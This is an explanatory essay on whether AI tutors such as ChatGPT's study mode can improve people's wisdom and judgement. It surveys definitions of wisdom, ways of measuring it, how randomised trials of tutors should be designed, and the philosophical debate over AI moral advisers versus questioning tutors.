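# Can AI tutors make people wiser, and how would we know?

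## What wisdom is, and what an AI tutor is meant to do

An AI tutor is an AI system designed to build the user's own ability rather than complete their task for them, as an ordinary chatbot does. Most of these tutors teach school and university subjects. Fewer try to improve people's judgement about what to do in situations such as a failing friendship, a job offer or a quarrel over money. Psychologists and philosophers call good judgement of this kind wisdom, and they have long argued about what else wisdom includes.

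Suppose Ruth lent her brother $6,000 two years ago to keep his business open. He has not mentioned the money since. Last week he posted photos of a beach holiday. In three weeks the family will meet for their mother's seventieth birthday. Ruth types the story into a chatbot and asks whether she should confront him.

An ordinary chatbot would probably answer her. It might recommend a private phone call before the party, offer an opening line that avoids blame, and propose repayment at $250 a month. This could be good advice, quite possibly better than anything Ruth would have thought of that evening. A questioning tutor would hold the advice back. It might ask whether she wants the money or an acknowledgement from the conversation, what she actually knows about her brother's finances, and how he would tell the story of the loan. Then it would have her settle on a plan and name its weakest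 point. Ruth does more of the work this way, and it takes her longer.

Ruth's decision draws on several abilities that are easy to confuse. With enough knowledge, she could say whether a loan without paperwork is legally a loan. Intelligence, in the everyday sense of working things out quickly, helps her see that $250 a month clears the debt in two years. Critical thinking means judging claims and arguments by their reasons and evidence. She needs it to question her own conclusion that her brother could have repaid her, because the photographs don't show who paid for the trip. She could have all of these and still ring him on the wrong day in the wrong tone, or get the money back but lose her relationship with him. She needs wisdom to decide whether to raise the loan at all, when, and for what purpose.

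In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case, in which a mother advises her children, who are fighting over money. They ask why people call her advice wise but would not call someone wise for solving a hard integral. They answer that wisdom deals with intractable problems. Ruth's problem is intractable because she has no common scale for weighing $6,000 against her relationship with a sibling, and she cannot list everything her brother might do. There are many rules of thumb, but they conflict ("look before you leap", "he who hesitates is lost"), so she also needs a way to choose among them and to notice when the chosen one has stopped working.

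Wisdom, as psychologists measure it, also differs from intelligence. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, summarise a study that compared people's wisdom scores with 33 measures of intelligence, personality and thinking style. Intelligence explained 2 per cent of the variation in wisdom scores beyond what the other measures explained, while thinking style and creativity explained 15 per cent. The 2 per cent understates the contribution of intelligence because it excludes the overlap with other measures, but wisdom scores are still clearly not just IQ scores.

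### Three accounts of wisdom

The oldest account of wisdom still in regular use is Aristotle's. Book VI of his *Nicomachean Ethics* describes practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the capacity to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole, and to act on the result. Aristotle distinguishes it from science, which concerns things that could not be otherwise, because nobody deliberates about those. He also distinguishes it from craft, because craft aims at a product, while good action is its own end. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is healthy. Ruth may likewise believe that honesty is good for families, but that will not help her until she can tell how honesty would affect this brother this month. Aristotle thought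 this ability comes with experience.

He also asked why we need to become wise ourselves when we could obey someone who already is, just as people who want to be healthy follow a doctor's instructions rather than study medicine. He replied that wisdom is worth having for itself, and that a person acts well only by choosing the act for its own sake. Someone who does the right thing under instruction, or by luck, has not yet acted as a good person does. Similarly, someone who reaches the right conclusion from a false premise has not deliberated well. On this view, Ruth could follow the chatbot's excellent plan exactly and become no wiser.

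Psychologists came to the subject much later. From the 1980s Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise, comparable to a chess master's, in the conduct and meaning of life. They gave people problems about fictitious strangers (a girl of 15 wants to get married right away: what should one consider and do?) and had trained judges rate the spoken answers. As Baltes and Staudinger set out, the judges look for five things:

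- rich factual knowledge about life and human nature
- rich knowledge of how to handle life's problems, such as ways of giving advice or weighing goals
- attention to a person's whole life and circumstances
- tolerance of differing values
- recognition and management of uncertainty

In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met to find out how much they agreed on, and they published the result as the common wisdom model. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) names its two components as moral aspirations and "perspectival meta-cognition", which means thinking about one's own thinking while considering other points of view as well as one's own. The University of Waterloo, where the psychologist Igor Grossmann led the project, lists a sense of shared humanity, concern for the common good and the pursuit of truth as the moral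 aspirations. It lists humility about one's own knowledge, adapting to context, engaging with other viewpoints and trying to balance them as the parts of perspectival metacognition.

These accounts differ over how rare wisdom is. The Berlin group thought of it as a form of excellence that, like any expertise, takes long and intense practice. Johnson and colleagues hold that most people are wise at some moments and foolish at others. The field has moved towards this second view. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate describe a shift from describing rare exemplars to studying the processes behind sound judgement under uncertainty. The difference matters for AI tutors because a few weeks of questions might strengthen a habit that people already have and use unevenly, but would hardly produce the expertise the Berlin group had in mind.

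### Are good aims part of it?

The deepest disagreement is about whether wisdom requires being good. Suppose Ruth sees that her brother would do anything to avoid a scene in front of their mother, so she brings up the loan during the birthday toast. She has read him accurately, chosen her moment and got her money. Aristotle calls this ability cleverness, which means being able to achieve whatever goal one has set. He thinks practical wisdom requires cleverness but also a good goal. He argues that bad character distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing, so their reasoning starts from the wrong goal even if the later steps are sound. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

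Modern researchers disagree about whether wisdom requires morality. In *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey*, Grossmann (2021) surveyed 135 scholars from psychology, philosophy, education and cognitive science. Almost half said that morality is necessary for wisdom, and about a quarter called it a precursor. These proportions are rough because the survey was only in English and did not sample the field systematically. The Berlin group had left good intentions out of its five criteria for wisdom, reasoning that good intentions accompanied nearly all of the criteria, but by 2000 Baltes and Staudinger were considering adding them explicitly.

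The common model includes moral aspirations, but the researchers who proposed it disagree about them. *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021) reports that Monika Ardelt wanted a stronger element of compassionate love, Justin Brienza doubted that wisdom needs a moral grounding, and Grossmann, whose position was between theirs, conceded that the moral part remained underspecified. *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020) criticizes the model for leaving unclear how the moral component relates to the reasoning component. Kristjánsson and colleagues, who defend an updated Aristotelian view, add that taking another person's perspective shows how that person sees things, which may not be the right way to see them, and provides no motive to act well. They argue that wisdom should include an overall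 picture of a good life, which provides that motive, and the ability to bring one's emotions into line with it.

A sceptic about the moral requirement has a reasonable reply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that where people deal with the same partners repeatedly, or have a reputation to keep, looking after the common good may be the best strategy even for the selfish. Ruth will know her brother for the rest of her life, so the trick at the birthday party would probably do her more harm than $6,000 could make up for. The reply works less well for someone selling a faulty car to a stranger. That seller can succeed through skill without ever needing to be decent, and most people would hesitate to call such a seller wise.

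For that reason, the most useful definition of wisdom includes both decent aims and good judgement about how to act in uncertain, contested or personal matters. Wise reasoning is a narrower term for the thinking habits that researchers score as signs of wisdom. These include intellectual humility (recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being ready to revise them), expecting situations to change, considering other people's viewpoints, and looking for compromise or resolution. A person could learn all of these habits from a tutor and still use them for bad ends, such as manipulating a sibling.

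People with good aims can also reason wisely and still act unwisely. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Glück (2020) uses herself as an example. After twenty years of studying wisdom, she can answer a stranger's problem in a way that would probably score as wise, but she still sometimes yells and slams doors in family conflicts. She accepts the common model as an account of wise reasoning, but argues that wise behaviour also takes skill with emotions, especially one's own. Ruth's composure with a chatbot on a quiet evening is therefore only partial evidence of how she will act when her brother gets angry.

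### Tutors, study modes and the terms of the evidence

Designers of AI tutors most often borrow the method of Socratic tutoring, which uses questions to make learners state, test and revise their own reasoning. It works against cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid such as a notebook, a calculator or a chatbot. Offloading is often sensible. Ruth loses nothing she cares about if software works out the instalments, but it is more worrying if she lets the software weigh the decision for her.

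The best-known product of this kind is ChatGPT's study mode. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mix of Socratic questions, hints, prompts to reflect and quizzes, pitched to the user's level. At launch it ran on custom system instructions, which are standing directions the company gives the model before the user's messages. OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, says the mode is available on all plans and may still sometimes give a direct answer. Parents can schedule hours in which a teenager's new chats start in study mode, and some universities and schools can require it. Everyone else can switch it off mid-conversation, on the desktop website with the backspace key. Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a comparable Learning Mode, which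 guides students towards an answer without simply doing the work for them, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.

The uses OpenAI lists are all study tasks: homework, exam preparation, course notes and practice questions. Ruth can turn the mode on for her question, but OpenAI built it for problems that mostly have correct answers. Good results in algebra would bear on wisdom only if students applied the same habits to problems unlike those they had practised, which researchers call transfer.

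*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) shows how to test this. For four weeks, 149 people kept a diary about the main social event of each day. They were randomly assigned to write about themselves either in the third person ("Chris thinks…", 77 people) or as "I" (72 people). Before and after the four weeks, everyone came to a laboratory and reflected on a recent conflict of their own, with no instruction to use the third person. Raters who did not know which group each person was in scored these reflections for wise reasoning. Because people reflected on a new conflict after the four weeks, the design tests whether the habit outlasts the exercise. It is a fairly easy test of transfer, since the diaries were also about social events. A decision about a career or an operation would be a harder test.

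This is a randomised trial because people are assigned to groups by chance. If they had picked their own group, the more reflective ones might have preferred the stranger exercise, and a later difference could have come from them rather than from the writing. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference to the exercise if it is larger than luck would produce. They usually report the difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the trained group averages 5 points more, the effect size is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of 0.2 puts the average trained person ahead of about 58 per cent of the untrained group, and an effect of 0.5 ahead of about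 69 per cent.

### Three possible outcomes

With the chatbot open, Ruth may well write her brother a better message than she would have alone. That is valuable, particularly to her brother, but we can't tell from the message alone how much of the judgement in it was hers.

If an AI tutor has improved someone's judgement, the improvement should show later, on a different problem and without the AI's help. Suppose that six months after someone's sessions with a tutor, a colleague takes credit for her project in a meeting and she has to respond on the spot. If the sessions have made her quicker to ask herself what she doesn't know and how the colleague sees the situation, she has gained a skill she can use without the tutor. Researchers look for this in unassisted performance, which is how well a person does with no AI available.

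Dependence is the opposite result, in which Ruth handles the meeting worse, or gives up on it sooner, than she would have if she had never used the AI. Nobody can observe how she would have done without it, so researchers need a comparison group of similar people who didn't use it. Someone who consults a chatbot every day but copes just as well when it is down is not dependent in this sense, though someone who uses it once a week may be. Ruth could also become dependent while her messages get better, because the same months of use could improve what she writes with the AI and weaken what she does in the meeting.

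## How a change in someone's judgement can be measured

To learn whether months of chatbot use have changed someone's judgement, researchers first need a way to score it. They have tried questionnaires, interviews, tests, forecasts and records of how people's decisions turned out, but these measures agree only weakly. About 90 Austrians took both a well-known wisdom questionnaire and the Berlin group's interview, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. A tutor could easily raise one score without changing the other.

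An instrument should at least be reliable, which means it gives similar readings when nothing has changed. For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. For interviews and essays, they check whether two raters give the same marks. They can also measure the same people again later and correlate the two sets of scores. An instrument also has to be valid, meaning it measures what its makers intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* gives the example of a bathroom scale that always shows too low a weight, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

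### Asking people about themselves

The simplest method is to ask people to describe themselves. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 statements about thinking, self-reflection and feeling for others, such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues found that the scale had good internal consistency among 240 people (alpha = 0.87). But almost anyone can see which answer is the wise one, and it takes some wisdom to admit that you don't always look at all sides.

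Brienza and colleagues checked for self-flattery with a second questionnaire. People who strongly agree with "I never regret my decisions", for instance, are probably deceiving themselves. Scores on Ardelt's scale correlated at 0.36 with self-deception and at 0.40 with presenting oneself too favourably to others, so a high score may partly reflect self-flattery.

The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale asks people to recall one recent conflict, answer questions about where they were and what happened, and then rate 21 statements about what they did at the time, such as "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective". Ratings were consistent across the statements (alpha was about 0.9), and their correlations with both kinds of self-flattery were close to zero. Asking about a concrete event seems to keep those correlations low. When the researchers reworded the statements as general habits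 and gave them to 501 students, the correlations rose to 0.17 and 0.30.

People may still misjudge how they reasoned. In one test, 202 people wrote about the 2014 conflict over Crimea and rated their own thinking as they wrote. Trained raters then scored the texts, and their scores were only weakly related to the self-ratings. Questionnaire scores also changed a good deal over time. When 290 people repeated the questionnaire at least two years later, about a new conflict, the correlation between their earlier and later scores was 0.48.

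This difficulty is greater for questionnaires on intellectual humility. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) used six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", each rated from 1 to 7. Answers to the six statements were consistent with one another (alpha between 0.86 and 0.90). In the control group, scores before and after an unrelated chat correlated at 0.90, but this may partly reflect memory, since people can often remember what they ticked 15 minutes earlier.

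*Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a "humility paradox". Arrogant people may sincerely believe they are open to correction, while humble people notice their own lapses and rate themselves lower. If that is right, successful training could lower someone's score. A tutor that taught Ruth to notice how quickly she dismisses her brother's side would give her a new reason to disagree with the statement "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own".

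The best evidence that the problem is serious comes from a study of people arguing. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, had 303 people fill in a 22-item humility questionnaire and then filmed them discussing university tuition fees for 15 minutes. Linguists coded how often each speaker interrupted, gave way, engaged with what others said and presented opinions as beyond challenge. None of the questionnaire's four parts predicted the humility the linguists coded, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.05. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because one short debate is a small sample of anyone's conduct, but with 300 people the study would probably have detected even a correlation of 0.2.

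Rudnev and colleagues therefore ask about specific behaviour in three recent disagreements: one the person chooses freely, one in which they think they were wrong and one in which they think they were right. People report whether they did each of six behaviours, and then how much. The researchers tried this with 633 people in North America and 2,567 in rural Honduras. Between 74 and 81 per cent of the variation in humility was within the same person, from one disagreement to another. Ruth may be humble with her boss and stubborn with her brother, so a single reading is a poor measure of her general humility. The method still relies on people's own accounts of what they did.

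A total score can also hide changes in opposite directions. PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* describes a two-year study in which people with more humility towards others reported more meaning in life and fewer symptoms of depression. People with more humility about their own thinking reported less meaning and more symptoms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science advises researchers to report such parts separately, which seems right for studies of tutors too, because a tutor could leave someone doubting themselves more without listening any better.

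### Scoring what people say and write

The Berlin group avoided self-ratings by recording people as they thought aloud about a stranger's dilemma. In one problem, participants say what people could consider and do when they look back over their lives and realise that they have not achieved what they once planned. Trained raters mark the transcript from 1 to 7 on the five criteria described earlier. The speakers don't know the criteria, so they can't easily aim for them. Agreement between raters can be poor on the vaguer criteria. In the Austrian sample, pairs of trained students had a correlation of only 0.47 when they rated attention to a person's whole life and circumstances, although the ten ratings added together had an alpha of 0.85. The more basic weakness is that the dilemma belongs to someone else, so Judith Glück, who can give wise answers about strangers, would do well on this test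 even though she still slams doors at home.

In the diary experiment, people wrote about their own conflicts. Grossmann and colleagues had two raters, who did not know which group the writer was in, score each account from 1 to 5 on the habits of wise reasoning listed earlier. The raters scored the search for a compromise and interest in resolving the conflict separately, which made five themes. An account gets 1 for a theme it doesn't mention, 2 for one brief mention, 3 for several brief mentions, 4 for one mention developed in depth, and 5 for two or more such mentions. Suppose Ruth writes only that her brother never pays anyone back and that she is tired of being nice. She gets 1 on every theme. If she adds that she doesn't really know how his business is doing, she gets 2 for humility. If she also works out what she would need to find out before accusing him of anything, she gets 4.

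The raters agreed closely, with an agreement index above 0.84 on every theme (the maximum is 1). But most accounts scored low, with hardly any 3s or 5s and group averages below 2. On this scale, an improvement often means that someone who used to mention nothing now mentions one thing. Longer accounts also have more room for the themes, so researchers have to check, as Grossmann and colleagues did, that word count doesn't explain a result.

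The correlation between a person's scores before and after the diary month was 0.48. That is unsurprising, since people wrote about a different conflict each time, but it makes a single account a poor guide to an individual. One person's score would have to change by about two standard deviations for the change to be distinguishable from ordinary fluctuation at the usual 5 per cent level. Averaging four accounts per person on each occasion would raise the correlation to about 0.79, by the standard formula for combining repeated measurements. Few trials can do that much hand-scoring, so researchers usually draw conclusions about group averages and leave open which individuals improved.

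### Tests with better and worse answers

Critical-thinking tests are useful because some answers really are better than others. The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment has 25 everyday scenarios. *The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment and real-world outcomes* (Butler, Dwyer and colleagues, 2012) describes one in which a newspaper has reported crimes by prisoners who were released early, and a man wants the parole board sacked. Test-takers write down two questions they would want answered before deciding, then rate how useful each question on a ready-made list would be. A good question is how many parolees commit crimes in similar cities. *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking* (Butler, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.88 and a correlation of 0.93 between graders. The test is now retired, so new trials need a substitute.

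The two-step format is well suited to studying AI tutors because a purely multiple-choice test would miss one possible harm. Someone who is used to a chatbot listing the considerations might get worse at thinking of good questions but still be able to pick them out from a list.

According to Butler, most critical-thinking tests have been validated by their links with academic performance, and only a few have been shown to predict what people do in everyday life. They also leave out much of wisdom. Someone who asks excellent questions about parole statistics may not know how to talk to an angry brother.

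Tests of decision competence measure whether people's choices are consistent. The best known is the Adult Decision-Making Competence index, by Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff. A typical problem describes the same minced beef once as 80 per cent lean and later as 20 per cent fat, and a consistent person rates it equally both times. Consistency is worth having, but a person can be consistently selfish or wrong. People are also easy to coach on such problems. Once a tutor has explained the trick, they can spot it on the next test without changing how they shop.

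### Calibration and the Brier score

Much of good judgement is knowing how sure to be. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person calls events 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent of them happen. Researchers can test calibration by asking people to put probabilities on events that will soon be settled, then calculating a Brier score. For each event, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and a perfect forecaster gets 0.

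Suppose that six of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 90 per cent every time was off by 0.1 on the six that happened and by 0.9 on the four that didn't:

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33

A forecaster who said 60 per cent every time was off by 0.4 and 0.6:

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24

The second forecaster wins because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily. The first would have done better by saying 50 per cent every time, which always scores 0.25.

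The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown any ability to tell the ten events apart. Someone who gave 80 per cent to the six that happened and 30 per cent to the four that didn't would score 0.06. So if a tutor improves people's Brier scores, researchers have to check whether the users learned something about the events or just learned to sound less certain, which is still a gain for an overconfident person.

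Ten forecasts are also too few. If each event really has a 60 per cent chance and the events are independent, eight or more of the ten will happen about one time in six, and then the overconfident forecaster gets the better score. Everyone has to answer the same questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The method also needs questions with answers that can be checked. Ruth can put a probability on her brother repaying $1,000 by Christmas and later see whether he did, but she can't check in the same way whether she was right to ask him.

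### Real outcomes and other people's reports

If judgement matters, it should affect how people's lives go. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff also built an inventory of bad outcomes, from throwing out spoiled food to losing a home, and Butler and colleagues adapted it for students. Most items come in pairs, such as whether someone has ever bought groceries and whether they have ever thrown groceries out because they went bad. The score is the share of such opportunities that ended badly, so people who have never had a car get no credit for not crashing one. Butler reports that, in samples from several countries, people who scored higher on Halpern's test had fewer bad outcomes.

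One item in the inventory fits Ruth exactly: having lent someone more than $50 and never got it back. If her brother doesn't pay, the loan counts against her, even if helping him keep his business was kind and sensible given what she knew at the time. Over a few months, luck will affect outcomes much more than most differences in judgement will. Most items also count events from any point in a person's life, such as a night in jail, so the score can't fall after training. A trial would need a version that covers only the months since the trial began, and would have to run long enough for something to go wrong.

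People who know the participant can describe conduct that no test captures. Meagher, Leman and colleagues (2015) compared people's ratings of their own humility with the consensus of a group. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* used reports from acquaintances, which agreed to some extent with people's own ratings, at least when the acquaintances had known them for a long time. Different self-ratings agreed with each other more closely, and few of the acquaintances replied. Acquaintances' own interests can also bias their reports. Ruth's brother has seen more of her temper than anyone, but he might call her wise if she stopped bringing up the loan. These reports are most useful when the acquaintances don't know which group the participant was in.

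### Why scores earned with the AI's help mislead

All of these instruments can give wrong results if people use the AI while taking them. In a hypothetical trial, two groups start with the same average score on a test of judgement. One group works with an AI for two months, while the other practises on the same problems alone.

| | Before, without AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
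| AI users | 50 | 80 | 52 |
| People who practised alone | 50 | – | 58 |

Users' scores rise from 50 to 80 with the AI, and a company could truthfully advertise that 30-point gain. But the 80 measures the person and the AI together. Without the AI, its users score 52, which is 2 points above where they started, while people who practised alone score 58. The effect of the AI on the person, compared with practising alone, is therefore 52 − 58, or minus 6 points.

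If Ruth will always have the chatbot with her when she has to decide something, she may reasonably care most about the assisted score of 80, but it doesn't measure her own judgement. An assisted score can also understate how well people judge on their own. A tutor that withholds answers might get people only to 55 during the sessions and leave them at 62 afterwards, so a trial that measured only the assisted score would reject the better product.

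The minus 6 depends on what the other group did. If a third group had done nothing for two months and stayed at 50, the AI's effect would be plus 2 compared with doing nothing and minus 6 compared with practising alone. Both figures would be correct. Many people who bring a family quarrel to a chatbot would not otherwise have spent the evening practising their judgement, so a good trial would include both comparison groups.

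Researchers also have to make sure that participants take the unassisted test without help. Many trials recruit and test people online, where participants can paste the questions into a chatbot, and those who have just spent two months using one are more likely to think of doing so.

### What a fair comparison needs

People tend to change a little during any study. They get used to the test, or become more reflective because they know that someone will read what they write. Researchers can separate these changes from the effect they are testing by using an active control group, which does something equally long and engaging but without the ingredient being tested. Mahjabin and Baten had their control group chat with the same AI for the same time about healthcare, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. Grossmann and colleagues' second diary experiment included a group that kept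 the diary with no instructions about pronouns, and that group's wise-reasoning scores also went up.

Even when both groups have equally long conversations, participants can guess what the researchers hope to see. Psychologists call the results of such guesses demand effects. Mahjabin and Baten instructed their AI to teach people awareness of the limits of their knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs. They then had participants rate statements about the same three things, such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". Participants who had spent twelve minutes discussing why people should do that knew the approved answer, unlike those who had talked about cats.

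The two researchers reply that earlier studies found little sign of people answering humility questionnaires just to look good. This is less convincing here, because those findings concern people in general, and these participants had just had a lesson on the topic. The researchers also say, fairly, that behavioural tests can mislead, since a person who stays polite in an argument may simply dislike conflict. Mahjabin and Baten tested participants again two weeks later, which can show that an answer has lasted, but people can remember a lesson for that long.

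A better remedy is to teach the control group the same ideas by some other means, such as a short text, so that both groups know what a humble answer looks like. Researchers can also present the later test as a separate study, or choose a treatment whose purpose is hard to guess. In the experiment by Hanel and colleagues, one group wrote about their most important personal value and the other about drinks they liked or disliked, and neither task mentioned humility. The linguists who coded the debates did not know which task each participant had done, and neither did the actor whom the researchers had placed in each discussion to keep the disagreement going.

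The timing and content of the final test matter as much. A test on the last day may reflect a passing mood, or the awkwardness of suddenly working without help, so a test weeks or months later is more informative. It should also check whether people can apply what they learned to new problems, ideally ones that differ more from the training than another quarrel of the same kind would. Researchers should name one main outcome in advance. If a trial tests five separate themes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is up to a 23 per cent chance of at least one apparent success even if the training does nothing.

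Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. In the first diary experiment, 26 per cent of the people who wrote in the third person missed the final session (57 of 77 came), compared with about 13 per cent of those who wrote as "I" (63 of 72 came). If those who left found reflection tiresome, the remaining third-person writers would look wiser on average even if the exercise did nothing. Grossmann and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusts for missing people, but such models only work if the recorded information explains who left. Dropout was less of a concern in Mahjabin and Baten's study, which had complete data for 174 of 200 people in one group and 172 of 200 in the other.

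### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs enough people for a real effect to stand out from chance. Researchers usually aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two equal groups, this requires about 16 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the effect size. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.) A medium effect of 0.5 therefore requires about 64 people per group, and a small effect of 0.2 requires about 400.

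The first diary experiment ended with about 60 people in each group, so a simple comparison of final scores could reliably have detected only an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations or larger. A trial of that size can easily miss a small but useful benefit.

School trials usually assign whole classes, because a teacher can't easily run two methods in one room. Pupils in a class share a teacher and influence each other, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. If the correlation between classmates' scores is 0.05, the required number of pupils is multiplied by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05, which is 2.2. Each group then needs 880 pupils instead of 400, or about 36 classes. If a fifth of the pupils will miss the final test, the researchers need to start with 1,100 per group.

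Adjusting for scores from before the trial can reduce these numbers, because those scores account for some of the differences between people. The required number is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between scores before and after. With blind-coded conflict accounts, where r was 0.48, the 400 becomes about 310. With the humility questionnaire, where r was 0.90 over a short interval, it becomes 76. Researchers therefore have an incentive to use the questionnaire, which is much cheaper to give, needs a quarter as many people and is more likely to produce a clear result. But participants can also most easily adjust their answers on it to please the researcher.

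### Results that may not hold for later models

By the time a careful trial is published, the AI it tested is usually out of date. Mahjabin and Baten's experiment had a follow-up of only two weeks, but it came out in 2026 and used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. If researchers teach pupils for a school year and test them again a year later, the model will be at least two years old when they report the results. The tutor may also change during the trial. OpenAI launched study mode using written instructions that it can edit at any time, so pupils who start in January may have a different tutor from those who started in September, even if its name is the same.

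A newer model could shift the results in either direction. Its questions might better target the weak points in Ruth's reasoning. Its advice might also be so good that she sees no reason to think for herself, in which case her assisted score would rise and her unassisted score would fall. Assisted scores probably go out of date fastest, since they depend directly on how capable the model is. Findings about how people learn, such as how much they gain from practising alone, should last longer.

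Researchers can plan for changes in AI models by testing a feature of the tutor instead of a particular product. For example, they can give everyone the same model and have it ask one group questions and give the other group answers. If the difference between the groups is similar with an older and a newer model, it is more likely to hold for the next one. Researchers can also publish the full instructions given to the AI, as Mahjabin and Baten did, so that others can repeat the experiment on a current model. Repeating an experiment every year is more practical when it involves a twelve-minute conversation than when it involves 72 school classes.

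## Why a tutor might improve judgement or weaken it: the arguments

Several years before ChatGPT came out in 2022, philosophers were arguing about machines that could improve people's moral judgement. They disagreed about whether such a machine should advise people or question them. Many of the hopes and worries about today's AI tutors appeared in that dispute.

### An adviser or a questioner

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software to help people live up to their own standards, which they often fail to do. Someone who cares about animals, for example, buys the wrong eggs because she has no time to research farms at the supermarket. The software would ask the user what she values, gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well each fits those values. Its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".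 Moral experts would set limits so that it never recommended acts such as theft. If Ruth told it that family peace matters most to her and money least, it would probably rank a private phone call first and a lawyer's letter last.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves Ruth with little to do except accept or reject the result. She doesn't have to understand how her values lead to the phone call, so if the machine stopped working, her decisions might be hardly better than before she had it. Lara and Deckers also doubt that she would question her values once a reliable machine had based its advice on them.

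Giubilini and Savulescu expect the adviser to make people think by giving advice they don't like. It might tell someone who wants to do as much good as possible that he should give most of his income to charity. He could then settle on giving a third, or decide that his moral theory is too demanding. But this only works when the advice is unwelcome. If Ruth already wanted to make the phone call, a recommendation to make it would give her no reason to examine anything.

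Lara and Deckers want the user to propose a solution first and make the final decision. The machine checks her facts, her use of words, her logic and whether she is too tired or hungry to decide well. Their sample questions include "Is this your last reason?" and "What do you mean with this word?" They care more about whether she learns to reason than about which option she picks. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI would improve people more than human instruction does only if it increased their capacity to decide for themselves.

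According to *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), AI can make people morally better only by showing them correct and convincing moral reasoning. Ruth might learn more from one good example of weighing a debt against a relationship than from ten questions she can't answer. A tutor could do both by asking for her reasoning first and then showing her a worked answer.

### Why questioning might work

The case for a questioning tutor runs roughly as follows:

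1. People hold beliefs that contradict each other, and overlook how a situation looks to others, without noticing.
2. They notice more of this when they have to state and defend their judgement.
3. After enough practice, they start to check for it without being asked.
4. An AI can provide this practice patiently, cheaply and at any hour.
5. So people who use such a tutor regularly will judge better on their own.

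A tutor's questions could plausibly expose a contradiction. Ruth might say that she doesn't care about the money and only wants respect, and a minute later say that $250 a month would settle the matter. It is much less certain that she would start to check herself unprompted. She could enjoy being questioned for a year and never question herself when alone, just as people can attend a weekly exercise class for years without exercising at home. She might also get better at explaining contradictions away.

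Lara and Deckers also admit that better reasoning may not change what someone does if strong emotions or a weak will get in the way. They hope, reasonably but without proof, that good arguments can gradually change people's feelings, that virtual reality could make the effects on distant people more vivid, and that people will act more readily on a decision they are proud to have reached themselves.

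An AI tutor is always available, which is an advantage because few people have a friend who will patiently question them at midnight. But the same product can also write Ruth's message for her at any hour, and on a bad evening she will probably prefer that. A friend may also know her brother, while the tutor has only her side of the story.

### What help takes away

The most common objection to AI help is that people build skill through effort and help removes the effort, so people who get a lot of help will build less skill. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) calls the useful kind of effort "desirable difficulties". It distinguishes performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which shows later. In one study it describes, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids, either one type at a time or mixed together.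 A week later, those who had practised on mixed problems solved 63 per cent of new ones, against 20 per cent for the others. People also remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if someone gives it to them.

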